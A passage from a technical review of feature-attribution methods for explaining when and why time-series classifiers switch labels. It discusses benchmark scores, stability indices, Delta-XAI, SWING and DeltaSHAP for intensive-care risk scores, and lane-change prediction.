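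FIT and WinIT also treat duplicate information in opposite ways. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and the classifier needs only one of them. FIT keeps one feature and uses a generator to fill in the rest. It gives each sensor full credit, because the generator can infer either reading from the other. WinIT removes one feature and keeps the rest. It gives neither sensor any credit, because the classifier still has the other one. Both results correctly describe what each method calculated, but an engineer who looks only at WinIT's scores might disconnect both sensors.

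### The rankings did not last

A single method's scores vary a good deal between studies. Plain occlusion scored 0.894 on the spike data in the original tests and 0.187 in those of Leung and colleagues, where the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.332. On the state data, FIT scored 0.171 in one study and 0.23 in the other, and WinIT scored 0.26.

The ranking of methods can even depend on how the precision–recall curve is drawn. Dynamask, which learns a deletion mask much like the one used on heartbeats, scored 0.278 on the state data, ahead of WinIT. Its masks are almost binary, so thousands of observations share the same mask value, and the curve has only a few points. The score therefore depends on how those points are joined. When they were not joined by straight lines, Dynamask's score fell to 0.038, while WinIT's stayed at 0.26.

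By 2025 the ranking of methods on these data sets had largely reversed. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) tested more than ten methods on new versions of the state and switch-feature data, and reported the area under the precision curve, which averages precision over thresholds. On the state data, FIT scored 0.483, augmented occlusion 0.809 and DeepLIFT 0.926. LIME, which had been at chance level in 2020, scored 0.944.

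LIME scored higher mostly because the answer key changed. The new key marks the decisive feature at every step, whereas the original marked it only when the state changed, so a method that highlights a feature for as long as the state lasts is now scored as correct instead of wrong. In terms of the distinction drawn earlier with the small network, the new key tests explanations of why the label is what it is, and the original tests explanations of why it changed. The 2025 ranking is therefore a poor guide to methods for explaining switches, and the 2020 and 2021 rankings leave out newer methods that have since joined or replaced the ones they cover. Anyone choosing a method now would have to test the current ones against the original key.

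### What an answer key proves

An answer key records how the researchers generated the labels, but the classifier may have learned to predict them in another way. A faithful explanation would then score poorly. Jang and colleagues make this objection to synthetic tests in general, and it applies especially to the state data, where the classifier must infer the hidden state from the features. In the first state, the label depends on only one feature. But a sharp fall in another feature, which the answer key counts as irrelevant, is good evidence that the state has changed, so even an ideal classifier would respond to it. Some of FIT's false alarms may therefore correctly describe the classifier, and the published scores don't show how many.

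Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues add in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022) that a classifier may need only part of the planted signal. In their artificial data, each series has six features, two of which contain a short burst of a faster wave with a frequency between 10 and 50. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. If one frequency is 50, the sum is at least 60 whatever the other frequency is, so the classifier can ignore the second wave. An explanation scored against a key that marked both waves would then be marked down for leaving out a wave the classifier did not use.

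Turbé and colleagues graded explanations by replacing the observations with the highest attributions by noise, a few at a time, and measuring how fast the score of the predicted class fell. During training, they had replaced random blocks covering up to 80% of each series with the same kind of noise, so that the altered series would not be unlike anything in the training data.

Shapley value sampling estimates SHAP's averages by adding the observations in many random orders. For an LSTM that reads the series in both directions, its area under the curve of falling scores was 0.554, compared with 0.480 for integrated gradients and 0.302 for a random ranking. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values with less computation, scored 0.291, so it was no better than chance on this network. Shapley value sampling also did best on two real data sets with this LSTM, but it was the slowest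 of the six methods tested.

Attributions that ranked the observations well still did not reliably measure how much each one contributed to the score. An observation with an attribution of 0.1 mattered more than one with 0.05, but removing it did not necessarily lower a score of 1 by 10%. This is a problem for explaining label switches, because an engineer would like to add up the contributions to see which ones pushed the margin past zero. The training procedure also limits how far the results apply, because a classifier trained without artificial gaps may depend on different observations. The test is therefore more useful for new classifiers than for one already in use in a hospital or a car.

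Removal tests and answer keys can disagree even when the classifier is accurate. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* compared the two on eight artificial data sets with two classes each. Attributions for one class scored higher against the answer key in seven of the eight, while those for the other class scored higher on the removal test in six. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two grades averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the data set and class. The grades were closer on the two data sets in which the planted pattern was a raised level lasting 30 or 60 steps, but both were fairly low there. The likely reason is that the attribution methods marked the edges, where the level changed, while the answer key marked the whole stretch. An edge may be enough to identify the class. The classifiers were convolutional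 networks, which process a series with sliding filters, so the size of the disagreement may differ for recurrent ones.

Jang and colleagues found a similar split on the switch-feature data. Extrmask, a mask-based method, matched the answer key best, with a score of 0.978. They then removed observations one by one in order of importance and added up the absolute changes in the output. By that measure Extrmask scored 0.174, below integrated gradients at 0.196 and their own method, TIMING, at 0.208. TIMING is a variant of integrated gradients that leaves random stretches of the series at their real values and, as a result, loses completeness. They designed the measure along with the method, and they note that alternating removals that raise the output with removals that lower it can inflate the score. On hospital records, FIT and WinIT both scored far below integrated gradients by the same measure.

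With artificial data, one can check more directly whether a classifier uses the planted cause by changing that cause and running the classifier again. Deleting the first spike in the decisive feature should move the switch to the next spike in that feature, or remove the switch if there is none. Moving the spike ten steps later should delay the switch by ten steps. If the classifier passes on nearly every series, it is using the planted cause, and only then can that cause be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier. A classifier would probably pass on the spike data. The state data are less suitable because no single observation determines when the classifier registers a new state.

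Studies would be easier to compare if they shared a set of test series. Researchers had been rebuilding such data from scratch for each study, so Baer (2026) released *xaitimesynth*, software that plants a pattern in background noise, records its location and computes the standard evaluation metrics. Researchers who use it still have to check what the classifier learned.

### Steady explanations can still be wrong

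Some tests check whether an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, which doesn't require knowing the true cause of a switch. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran the reverse of this test on FIT by replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. FIT's rankings drifted away from the original ones, as they should, because an explanation that stays the same after the weights are randomized cannot be describing the classifier.

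Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether attributions move with the signal. They took single-feature recordings, such as power demand, and placed each one at the beginning, middle or end of a larger frame of random noise. Because the recording itself didn't change, its observations should have kept the same order of importance. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

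On the power demand data, a method that shuffles observations and measures the effect gave nearly all the importance for the LSTM to the last few steps, wherever the recording was. The rankings therefore agreed closely, with a τ of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for a transformer. But Balestra and colleagues also checked how much of the recording was among the most important observations. For the LSTM, the share was 4% when the recording was at the beginning of the frame and zero in the other two positions. Random attributions would have done better, because the recording filled 15% of the frame.

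Either the explanation or the network may be at fault. An LSTM that forgets quickly depends mostly on its last inputs, and a faithful explanation should then highlight them. But when the recording comes early, the last steps contain only noise, so a classifier that relied on them could not be accurate. Finding out which is at fault would require comparing the classifier's accuracy across the three positions. In either case, high consistency was not evidence that the explanation was right.

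For label switches, the most relevant stability test is one that follows explanations through time. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an Explanation Reliability Index with several parts. The part for time compares the attributions $E_t$ at neighbouring steps:

$$D = \frac{d(E_1, E_2) + d(E_2, E_3) + \cdots + d(E_{T-1}, E_T)}{T-1}, \qquad \text{index} = \frac{1}{1+D}.$$

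Here $d$ is a distance between two lists of attributions, and $D$ is the average distance the attributions move per step. The index is 1 if the attributions never change and falls towards 0 as they move more. This index is reasonable for an electricity forecast that changes slowly from hour to hour, where explanations that changed sharply would be hard to use.

At a real switch, however, the explanation ought to change. The answer key for the spike data, treated as an explanation, is 1 for the decisive observation and 0 for everything else. Over 80 steps it rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its average movement is 2/79 and its index is 0.975. An explainer that always returned zero would get a perfect 1. The penalty is small here because there is only one switch in 80 steps, but with 20 isolated causes in the same series, the correct explanation would get 0.66.

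The index also doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. With ordinary straight-line distance, an explanation that moves from one feature to another in a single step covers the same total distance as one that takes ten steps, so blurring the moment of the switch doesn't change the score.

In published results, uninformative explanations can score higher on the index than useful ones. For an LSTM that forecast Norwegian electricity demand, random attributions had an average movement of 0.006 and scored 0.99, while integrated gradients had an average movement of 0.949 and scored 0.51. In another comparison, a constant explanation scored 1.0 although the features it selected had no predictive value. Multiplying each input by its gradient scored only 0.21, but a linear model built on the features this method selected explained 87% of the variation in the target.

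Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient, and they accept that explanations may change abruptly when the underlying signal does, but the formula does not account for this. In simulated series, the time of every planted change is known, so one could calculate the index separately for the steps around the changes and for the steps between them. A good explainer of label switches should score high between the changes and lower around them.

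## Intensive-care risk scores: attributing the change itself

A patient with a sepsis risk of 50% is getting worse if the risk was 10% an hour ago, and recovering if it was 90%. An explanation of the 50% alone can't distinguish the two cases. Kim and colleagues describe a patient whose risk jumps from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. A doctor wants to know what lowered it, but an ordinary attribution of the 70% score still highlights whatever is keeping the risk high. Kim and colleagues' framework, Delta-XAI, therefore attributes the change between two scores. In *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) studied the same problem for models that predict brake pad failures in turbines.

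Most of the evidence comes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from more than 41,000 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. An LSTM takes 48 hours of a patient's vital signs and laboratory results and estimates the probability that the patient will die within the next 24 hours. For each new score, the window moves forward by one hour and the LSTM processes it from scratch.

### Making the change the output to explain

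Let $f(X_T)$ be the probability of one class after the network has read the window $X_T$, which ends at time $T$. For an earlier time $T_1$ and a later time $T_2$, Delta-XAI defines a new function,

$$g = f(X_{T_2}) - f(X_{T_1}).$$

The input to $g$ is the data covering both windows, and its output is the change in probability. Existing attribution methods can run on $g$ as on any other model. Occlusion, for example, hides a reading, recomputes both probabilities and records how much their difference changes. Kim and colleagues adapted 14 methods in this way, and only four needed small modifications.

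A simpler approach is to explain the two scores separately and subtract one attribution from the other. This gives the same answer as attributing the change directly if the method is linear, meaning that its attribution of the difference between two functions equals the difference between their attributions. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are both linear as long as the baseline stays fixed.

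Subtracting one deletion mask from another does not reliably explain a change in risk, because a mask shows that a reading matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. Suppose a patient's blood pressure added 0.2 to the risk an hour ago and now, after treatment, subtracts 0.2. The mask gives it a 1 both times, so subtraction leaves 0, although blood pressure accounts for a fall of 0.4. Kim and colleagues used Dynamask to compare subtracting masks with explaining the change in risk, $g$, directly. For each method, they removed the 50 highest-ranked readings and measured how much the change in probability moved. The removal score was 0.14 with subtracted masks and 11.72 when the mask explained $g$ directly.

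### New readings, old readings and readings that drop out

For a linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, the change splits into three sums. Let $a_t(T)$ be the total attribution of all readings from step $t$ to the score at time $T$, and let $W$ be the length of the window. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(X_{T_2}) - f(X_{T_1}) ={}& \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1+1}^{T_2} a_t(T_2)}_{\text{newest readings}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_2-W+1}^{T_1}\left[a_t(T_2) - a_t(T_1)\right]}_{\text{delayed effects}}\\
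&- \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1-W+1}^{T_2-W} a_t(T_1)}_{\text{dropped readings}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof applies completeness at both times and subtracts one equation from the other, which cancels the baseline's score. The delayed effects are changes in the contributions of readings that are in both windows. The final sum subtracts the earlier contributions of readings that have left the window.

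A label can switch solely because an old reading drops out of the model's input window. For example, we can rerun the one-number network whose first input faded, starting from zero at each step and using only the last four inputs. At step 4, the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the state is 0.512, so the label is A. At step 5, the inputs are all 0 and the state is 0, so the label switches to B. The dropped input accounts for the entire fall of 0.512. An intensive care score can fall in the same way when an abnormal reading leaves a 48-hour window, even though the patient hasn't improved.

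A network that carries its state forward from the first input never drops a reading, so the dropped-readings sum disappears. But the baseline's score no longer has to cancel, because the two scores follow prefixes of different lengths. If $B_T$ is the score after $T$ baseline inputs, and $s_T$ is the score on the real prefix, completeness gives

$$s_{T_2} - s_{T_1} = \sum_{t=T_1+1}^{T_2} a_t(T_2) + \sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\left[a_t(T_2) - a_t(T_1)\right] + \left(B_{T_2} - B_{T_1}\right).$$

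The last term is the drift in the default score, which no reading causes. This drift is zero in the one-number network, where the formula attributes the whole fall of 0.1024 to the first input's delayed effect, but it was not zero in the digit classifier that changed its label from nine to seven while processing blank pixels. An engineer who applies Delta-XAI to a continuously running LSTM instead of a windowed one should therefore also run the baseline sequence and report how far its score drifts.

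### Integrated gradients along the patient's own history

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients scales every reading by the same fraction at each point along its straight path. Halfway along, the network's input is a patient whose heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation are all half their recorded values, in whatever units the network uses. The training data may not have included any such patient, and the network's gradients at that point are a poor guide to how it responds to real ones.

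SWING, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, changes integrated gradients in three ways. It uses the previous hour's window as the baseline instead of zeros. It runs from both baselines, the one for $T_1$ and the one for $T_2$, to both windows and averages the results. And it replaces the straight line with a chain of short lines through the windows the network read in between. If $I(a \to b)$ is the integrated-gradients attribution along that chain from the window ending at $a$ to the window ending at $b$, then

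$$\text{SWING} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[I(T_1{-}1 \to T_2) - I(T_1{-}1 \to T_1)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[I(T_2{-}1 \to T_2) - I(T_2{-}1 \to T_1)\right].$$

A small example shows what each change does. Let the window be a single hour and the risk score be the product of a rescaled pulse and a rescaled lactate level. (Lactate in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen.)

| Time | Pulse | Lactate | Score |
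|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 9:00 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 10:00 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The score rises by 0.40 between 9:00 and 10:00, and only lactate has changed.

| Attribution of the rise | Pulse | Lactate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline, subtracted | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| Previous hour as baseline | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both baselines, straight lines | +0.05 | +0.35 | 0.40 |
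| Both baselines, recorded path (SWING) | 0 | +0.40 | 0.40 |

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients splits a product equally, so the pulse gets half the credit for a rise during which it did not change. Using the previous hour as the baseline gives lactate the full 0.40. But the two explanations then start from different scores, 0.10 and 0.20, so their difference is 0.10 less than the rise. Using both baselines for each explanation restores completeness. The straight line from 8:00 to 10:00 still passes through combinations of pulse and lactate that the patient never had, which leaves the pulse with 0.05. The path through the 9:00 readings removes that error.

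In SWING's formula, everything before $T_1$ cancels because an integral along a path is the sum of the integrals along its segments. Each measurement's share, summed over the window, therefore equals its integral along the recorded path from $T_1$ to $T_2$.

SWING's allocation of credit to particular hours is harder to trust. When a window slides forward, every reading moves back one position, which the path represents as one value vanishing and another appearing. In the one-number network, with a window of five steps and zeros before the first input, the score falls by 0.1024 between steps 4 and 5. Taken literally, the published formulas give +0.154 to the first input, +0.064 to the blank at step 2 and −0.32 to the blank at step 3. These add up correctly to −0.1024, but the largest share goes to a blank step. Subtracting two ordinary zero-baseline attributions gives −0.1024 to the first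 input and nothing to the rest. When a switch may come from fading, SWING's totals for each measurement are therefore safer to rely on than its hour-by-hour map. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* addresses a related problem by attributing a reading's content and its position in the sequence separately.

### Dividing the change among the newest readings

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, took a narrower approach and explained only what the latest measurements contributed. They used Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. A Shapley value is a player's average contribution to the team's result over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the readings that arrived at the newest step. For $D$ features,

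$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{D!}\sum_{r}\big(v(E_r + j) - v(E_r)\big).$$

The sum runs over all $D!$ orders $r$ of the readings. The set $E_r$ contains the readings that come before $j$ in order $r$, and $E_r + j$ also includes $j$. The value $v$ of a set is the change in risk when the network receives only the new readings in that set. Each of the other readings keeps its last known value, a method called forward-filling.

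Suppose the predicted risk is 0.20 without any new readings, 0.30 with the new pulse alone, 0.35 with the new lactate level alone and 0.60 with both. If the pulse is added first, it contributes 0.10 and lactate contributes 0.30. If lactate is added first, it contributes 0.15 and the pulse contributes 0.25. The averages are 0.175 for the pulse and 0.225 for lactate, which add up to the full rise of 0.40. Unlike the scores from FIT and WinIT, these shares show a doctor whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

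With 32 features there are more than four billion subsets, so DeltaSHAP samples 25 random feature orders and considers only features measured at that step. It then rescales the features' shares to match the total change. The rescaling is unnecessary when all features share the same sampled orders, because the contributions in each order already add up to the total. Consistent with this, an ablation found identical removal scores without rescaling.

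DeltaSHAP explains the difference between the network's output with the new readings and its output at the same moment without them. The change shown on the monitor also includes the effects of time passing, such as old evidence fading or leaving the window. In the one-number network, the reading at step 5 and its forward-filled replacement are both zero. DeltaSHAP therefore finds a change of exactly zero at the step where the label switches. This is less misleading than attributing the switch to the zero, as FIT does, but it leaves the switch unexplained. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaSHAP may miss delayed effects. A display could show the difference between the two changes as a separate item, "effect of elapsed time", which would require one extra run of the network.

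### What the removal tests reward

Nobody knows the true cause of a change in a real patient's score, so both studies relied on removal tests. The main one for Delta-XAI applies to $g$ the measure that Jang and colleagues introduced with TIMING, the sum of the absolute movements as the readings go one by one:

$$\text{removal score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|g(X_k) - g(X_{k+1})\right|.$$

Here $X_k$ is the data with the $k$ highest-ranked readings removed. A higher score means a better ranking. A companion test removes the lowest-ranked readings first, so a lower score is better. Kim and colleagues removed 50 readings from windows that held more than 1,500, explained changes between neighbouring time steps, and reported the scores in thousandths. They also repeated both tests after averaging each reading's attributions over nearby windows.

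| Method on MIMIC-III, LSTM | Most important removed | Least important removed | Most important, averaged | Least important, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 22.27 | 18.20 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 24.87 | 26.11 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 16.50 | 27.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 16.14 | 29.46 |
| Occlusion | 13.14 | 44.02 | 17.79 | 16.92 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 7.11 | 12.07 |

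SWING did best on both of the basic tests. After averaging, WinIT did better than SWING when the most important readings were removed, and FIT and occlusion did better when the least important ones were. SWING also did less well against other methods over longer intervals. For changes over 24 time steps, its removal score was 41.07, below integrated gradients at 45.75 and TIMING at 58.83, although it still did best when the least important readings were removed. On a second set of records, used for predicting sepsis, SWING led the basic removal test with 3.10 to TIMING's 2.73 but trailed both TIMING and integrated gradients after averaging.

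The table's second column shows that, for every method except SWING, removing the 50 readings ranked least important changed the output more than removing the 50 ranked most important. The same was true of nine other methods that the table leaves out. A useful ranking should produce the opposite result. Either all 14 older methods rank these readings badly, or the test penalises them for something other than unfaithfulness. Scores for a random ranking would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any.

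One candidate is the value that replaces a removed reading. Many earlier tests used zero. Kim and colleagues showed that this more than doubled SWING's removal score compared with forward-filling, because the network was reacting to strange inputs. They measured strangeness as a generative model's error in reproducing the altered data, which was 0.840 for zeros, 0.222 for averages and 0.093 for forward-filled values. Forward-filling is clearly more realistic, but it isn't neutral between methods. It represents an absent reading by the one before it, and SWING similarly uses the window one step earlier as its baseline.

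The DeltaSHAP experiments suggest that the choice of replacement value can matter a great deal. On a removal test restricted to the newest readings, DeltaSHAP scored 22.59, against 13.95 for DeepLIFT, its closest rival. When DeltaSHAP filled gaps with zeros while the test still forward-filled them, its score fell to 8.49, below most of the methods it had beaten. Using a single random order instead of 25 lowered the score only to 22.14. Nearly all of the lead therefore came from matching the test's replacement value, and hardly any from averaging over many orders, which is the point of Shapley values. Delta-XAI's comparison leaves out DeltaSHAP, although several people worked on both, so it is unclear which would do better under the same conditions.

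A test that replaced readings with zeros produced a different ranking. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) applied their own implementation of SWING to a GRU that detects faults in simulated data-centre sensors. They hid up to eight of the highest-ranked readings and measured how much the change in score shrank on average over 50 windows.

| Method | Reduction in the score change |
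|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.0261 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.0236 |
| LIME | 0.0106 |
| Integrated gradients, previous window as baseline | 0.0061 |
| SWING | −0.0154 |

SWING came last, and hiding the readings it ranked highest made the change slightly larger. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did well on a test that replaces hidden readings with zeros, just as SWING did well on one that replaces them with earlier values. The two studies also differ in that Rajkumar and colleagues set SWING's baseline five steps back instead of one, used a single trained network and did not correct for multiple comparisons. So their result doesn't refute the hospital result, but it is a good reason to name the replacement value when calling any of these methods the most faithful.

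Simulated data could have avoided this dependence. Kim and colleagues ran SWING on the delayed-spike and switch-feature series, where the true causes are known, but again reported only removal scores. WinIT scored highest on the delayed spikes, at 426.69, compared with 317.95 for SWING. Comparing SWING's map with the known causes would show directly whether it marks the spike or a blank step nearby.

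### Steps at which the label changed

An appendix to the Delta-XAI paper reports results separately for neighbouring time steps where the predicted class changed and those where it stayed the same. These results are the most directly relevant to label switches.

| Removal score, most important readings | Label changed | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SWING | 323.55 | 22.54 |
| WinIT | 290.84 | 18.59 |
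| DeepLIFT | 230.31 | 12.61 |
| TIMING | 230.00 | 14.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 227.09 | 12.39 |

SWING still leads at label changes, but by a smaller relative margin than elsewhere. It scores 42% higher than integrated gradients at label changes, compared with 82% elsewhere, and 11% higher than WinIT, compared with 21% elsewhere. WinIT again overtakes it when attributions are averaged over nearby windows. At label changes, the correlation between attributions and the size of each reading's effect was 0.62 for SWING, 0.45 for integrated gradients and 0.27 for WinIT.

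If these two groups make up the main sample, SWING's averages of 323.55 for pairs where the label changed and 22.54 for the rest combine to 23.87 only if the label changed in about 0.4% of pairs. The headline results therefore describe almost entirely steps at which the label stayed the same. Switches are rare partly because only 2.5% of the windows precede a death, so the probability seldom crosses 0.5. A hospital that raised the alarm at a lower probability would see switches at other times, and the appendix has no results for those.

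There is also a mismatch between what Delta-XAI explains by default and what makes a label switch. By default, it picks the class whose probability rose most. With two classes, a switch from A to B always comes with a rise in B, so the default explains the right class. With three, it can miss the switch completely:

| Class | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.37 |
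| C | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The label switches from A to B although B has become less likely. The default would explain the rise of C, which was never the label. Kim and colleagues offer an alternative that subtracts the old top class's probability at the earlier time from the new top class's probability at the later time. Here that is 0.37 for B minus 0.40 for A, or −0.03, so the result mixes changes over time with differences between classes. In a two-class problem where A falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the result is 0.51 − 0.51 = 0, so there is nothing to attribute even though the label has switched.

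The margin $m_T$, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, has neither problem. One can apply the same attribution methods to its change, $m_{T_2} - m_{T_1}$. In the three-class example, the margin falls from 0.051 to −0.056, and the attributions divide that fall among the readings. A reading that changes C's probability receives attribution only if it also changes A's probability relative to B's.

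Even with two classes, the explanation of a switch can depend on whether it is based on probability or margin. Suppose the margin of A over B falls from 6 to 3 in one hour and from 3 to −0.5 in the next. The first hour accounts for almost half of the total fall in margin. But the probability of A falls only from 0.998 to 0.953 in that hour and then to 0.378, so the first hour accounts for 7% of the total fall in probability. The margin is better for showing a doctor when the patient began to improve, while the probability is more useful for judging how much the latest hour should alter the treatment. The published tests cover only probabilities, so nobody yet knows whether the methods would rank the same way on margins.

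### Explaining every update

A monitor that continually updates its score needs a new explanation for each update. SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation on the hospital data, compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients and 0.68 for WinIT. All three are fast enough for hourly scores.

Computation time matters more for sensors that report every few seconds. Rajkumar and colleagues therefore use a controller to decide when to compute a new SWING explanation. It keeps a running average of the score and of the score's usual distance from that average. It requests a new explanation when the score strays by more than a set multiple of that distance (2.5 for the temperature sensors), when the inputs drift unusually fast, or when the last explanation is 60 steps old. On a simulated 48-hour stream, it refreshed the explanation at 8.1% of steps for temperature and 4.6% for power. In a shorter timing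 test, the average computation time per step fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

Between refreshes, the screen shows the last explanation, which the software labels as cached context because it describes an earlier change. A score that slowly crosses the alarm threshold may never move far enough from its running average to trigger a refresh, so the label switch could appear beside an explanation up to 60 steps old, which is ten minutes at the simulated rate of one reading every ten seconds. In the simulation, 12 of 13 faulty periods got at least one fresh explanation. Forcing a refresh at every label switch would prevent outdated explanations there and require little extra computation, since switches are rare.

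*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) instead reduces the computation needed for each explanation. It explains survival models that predict the time until an event such as death and update the prediction at each visit. DynSurvX first computes one Shapley value for the whole history of each measurement. It then repeatedly halves the histories of the most important measurements, continuing only with intervals that have a large share of the attribution. This took 41% to 80% less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method that divides all the histories into intervals.

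The shortcut could hide the cause of a switch, because DynSurvX discards measurements with little overall importance before looking at their timing. Nguyen and Guilloux point out that such a measurement may still have a strong effect at one moment. A doctor also cannot explain a change by subtracting one DynSurvX explanation from the next, because the importance scores are unsigned and the intervals may have different boundaries at each visit. On records from breast cancer patients, three models with similar, moderate accuracy produced substantially different explanations. In intensive care, an explanation of a change may likewise reflect the chosen network more than the patient.

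### What clinicians have seen so far

Kim and colleagues compared SWING's explanations with medical knowledge in only one figure of examples. A sharp fall in systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk, a rise in oxygen saturation lowered it, and a steep drop in blood pH raised it. All three effects make medical sense, but a few chosen examples can't establish how often the explanations do. No clinician used the explanations to make a decision in either the Delta-XAI or the DeltaSHAP study.

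The closest user study tested explanations of single scores. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians to assess five synthetic patients. An LSTM trained on 284,302 hospital admissions had rated all five at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they saw three kinds of explanation. Integrated gradients showed how much each reading raised the risk. A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to differ for the risk to fall below the top 5%. A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the risk in the top 5%.

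All three kinds increased the participants' trust in the model and their reported understanding of it. The attributions had the strongest effects, which is encouraging for methods like SWING and DeltaSHAP, whose output takes the same form. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see several kinds together. But the baseline for integrated gradients was the median of 100 training patients, so the explanations showed why a patient's risk was higher than a typical patient's, not why it had changed since the last reading. The study also had no deliberately wrong explanations, so it is unclear whether the added trust depended on the explanations being right.

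That matters because different methods often disagree about the same score. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* examined how Australian critical care clinicians respond to such disagreements, which earlier research had treated mostly as a technical matter. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of prediction models for patients with sepsis, found that 64 studies reported some form of explanation, but few showed how it would change what clinicians do.

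Alerts often have little effect on care. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 other providers rated 362 sepsis alerts. In that survey, 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said an alert had prompted a change in care. A trial of change explanations could start from figures like these. It would show some clinicians why the risk is high and others why it has just risen, with some deliberately wrong explanations included. It would then record which group treats the right patients sooner.

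## Lane changes: tracing a manoeuvre prediction back through an LSTM

A lane-change classifier labels a car at each moment as keeping its lane, moving left or moving right. During a single manoeuvre, the label should switch once from "keep" to "left" or "right", then return to "keep" when the car has settled in its new lane. A camera can record when the car crosses the lane line, but it is hard to decide when the first switch should come, because drivers start to move before they reach the line and often decide to change lanes before they start to move.

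### When a lane change begins

De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, count a lane change as happening when the car's centre crosses the line. They label a car "left" if it will cross within a set time limit, which they varied from 3 to 6 seconds. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule to every video frame, with limits from 1 to 6 seconds.

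Others look for the start of the sideways movement. In *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) mark the start of a manoeuvre when the car is 0.2 metres from the middle of its lane and then drifts the same way for at least half a second. In *Situation Assessment for Planning Lane Changes*, Scheel, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to judge whether traffic conditions suit a lane change, and they mark the start when the car moves steadily towards the line at 0.213 metres per second. In *Predicting Future Lane Changes of Other Highway Vehicles using RNN-based Deep Models*, Patel, Griffin and colleagues (2018) instead predict whether the car will change lanes within half a second of a set future time.

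Suppose a car starts in the middle of its lane, 1.8 metres from the line, and drifts towards it at a steady 0.6 metres per second, crossing it three seconds later.

| Rule | Start, in seconds before the crossing |
|---|---|
| Crossing within 6 s (De Cristofaro and colleagues, longest limit) | 6.0 |
| Steady movement towards the line (Scheel and colleagues) | 3.0 |
| 0.2 m from the middle of the lane (Shi and colleagues) | 2.7 |
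| Crossing in 2 s, give or take 0.5 s (Patel and colleagues) | 2.5, ending at 1.5 |

The last rule would look odd on a live display. The correct label returns to "keep" 1.5 seconds before the crossing, when the car is clearly moving left, so even a perfect classifier would appear to reverse its prediction.

Under the six-second rule, the correct label switches three seconds before the car starts to move sideways. The only clues at that point are in the surrounding traffic, such as a slow lorry ahead, and the driver may not have decided yet. As *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) points out, a longer horizon allows an earlier warning but leaves the classifier with weaker cues. A well-calibrated classifier would raise the probability of "left" gradually, and its label would often switch later than the correct one. This delay lowers measured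 accuracy even if nothing in the data could have prevented it.

### How accurate the classifiers are

De Cristofaro and colleagues used highD, which contains drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Given two seconds of data, their best LSTM predicted lane crossings within three seconds with 94.4% accuracy and within six seconds with 78.5%. Their best transformer scored 96.7% and 83.9%. The LSTMs had at most two units per layer, so the gap may be due more to their small size than to their design.

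Under the six-second rule, the transformer labelled 157 of 974 lane changes "keep" and gave only 12 the wrong direction. Its misses began two to three seconds before the crossing, and training it with a longer limit did not change when they began. The main uncertainty is therefore when the label should change from "keep", rather than whether it should change to left or right.

High accuracy can also hide poor recognition of lane changes. The highD data that Shi and colleagues prepared for one-second predictions had up to 250 "keep" examples for each left or right change, so a model that always predicted "keep" would be right about 99.2% of the time. Their LSTM reached 99.7%. The macro F1 score is a fairer measure because it combines precision and recall for each class and gives the three classes equal weight. The LSTM scored 0.916 on highD and 0.770 on exiD, a collection of recordings from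 motorway ramps. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, beat the LSTM on both datasets.

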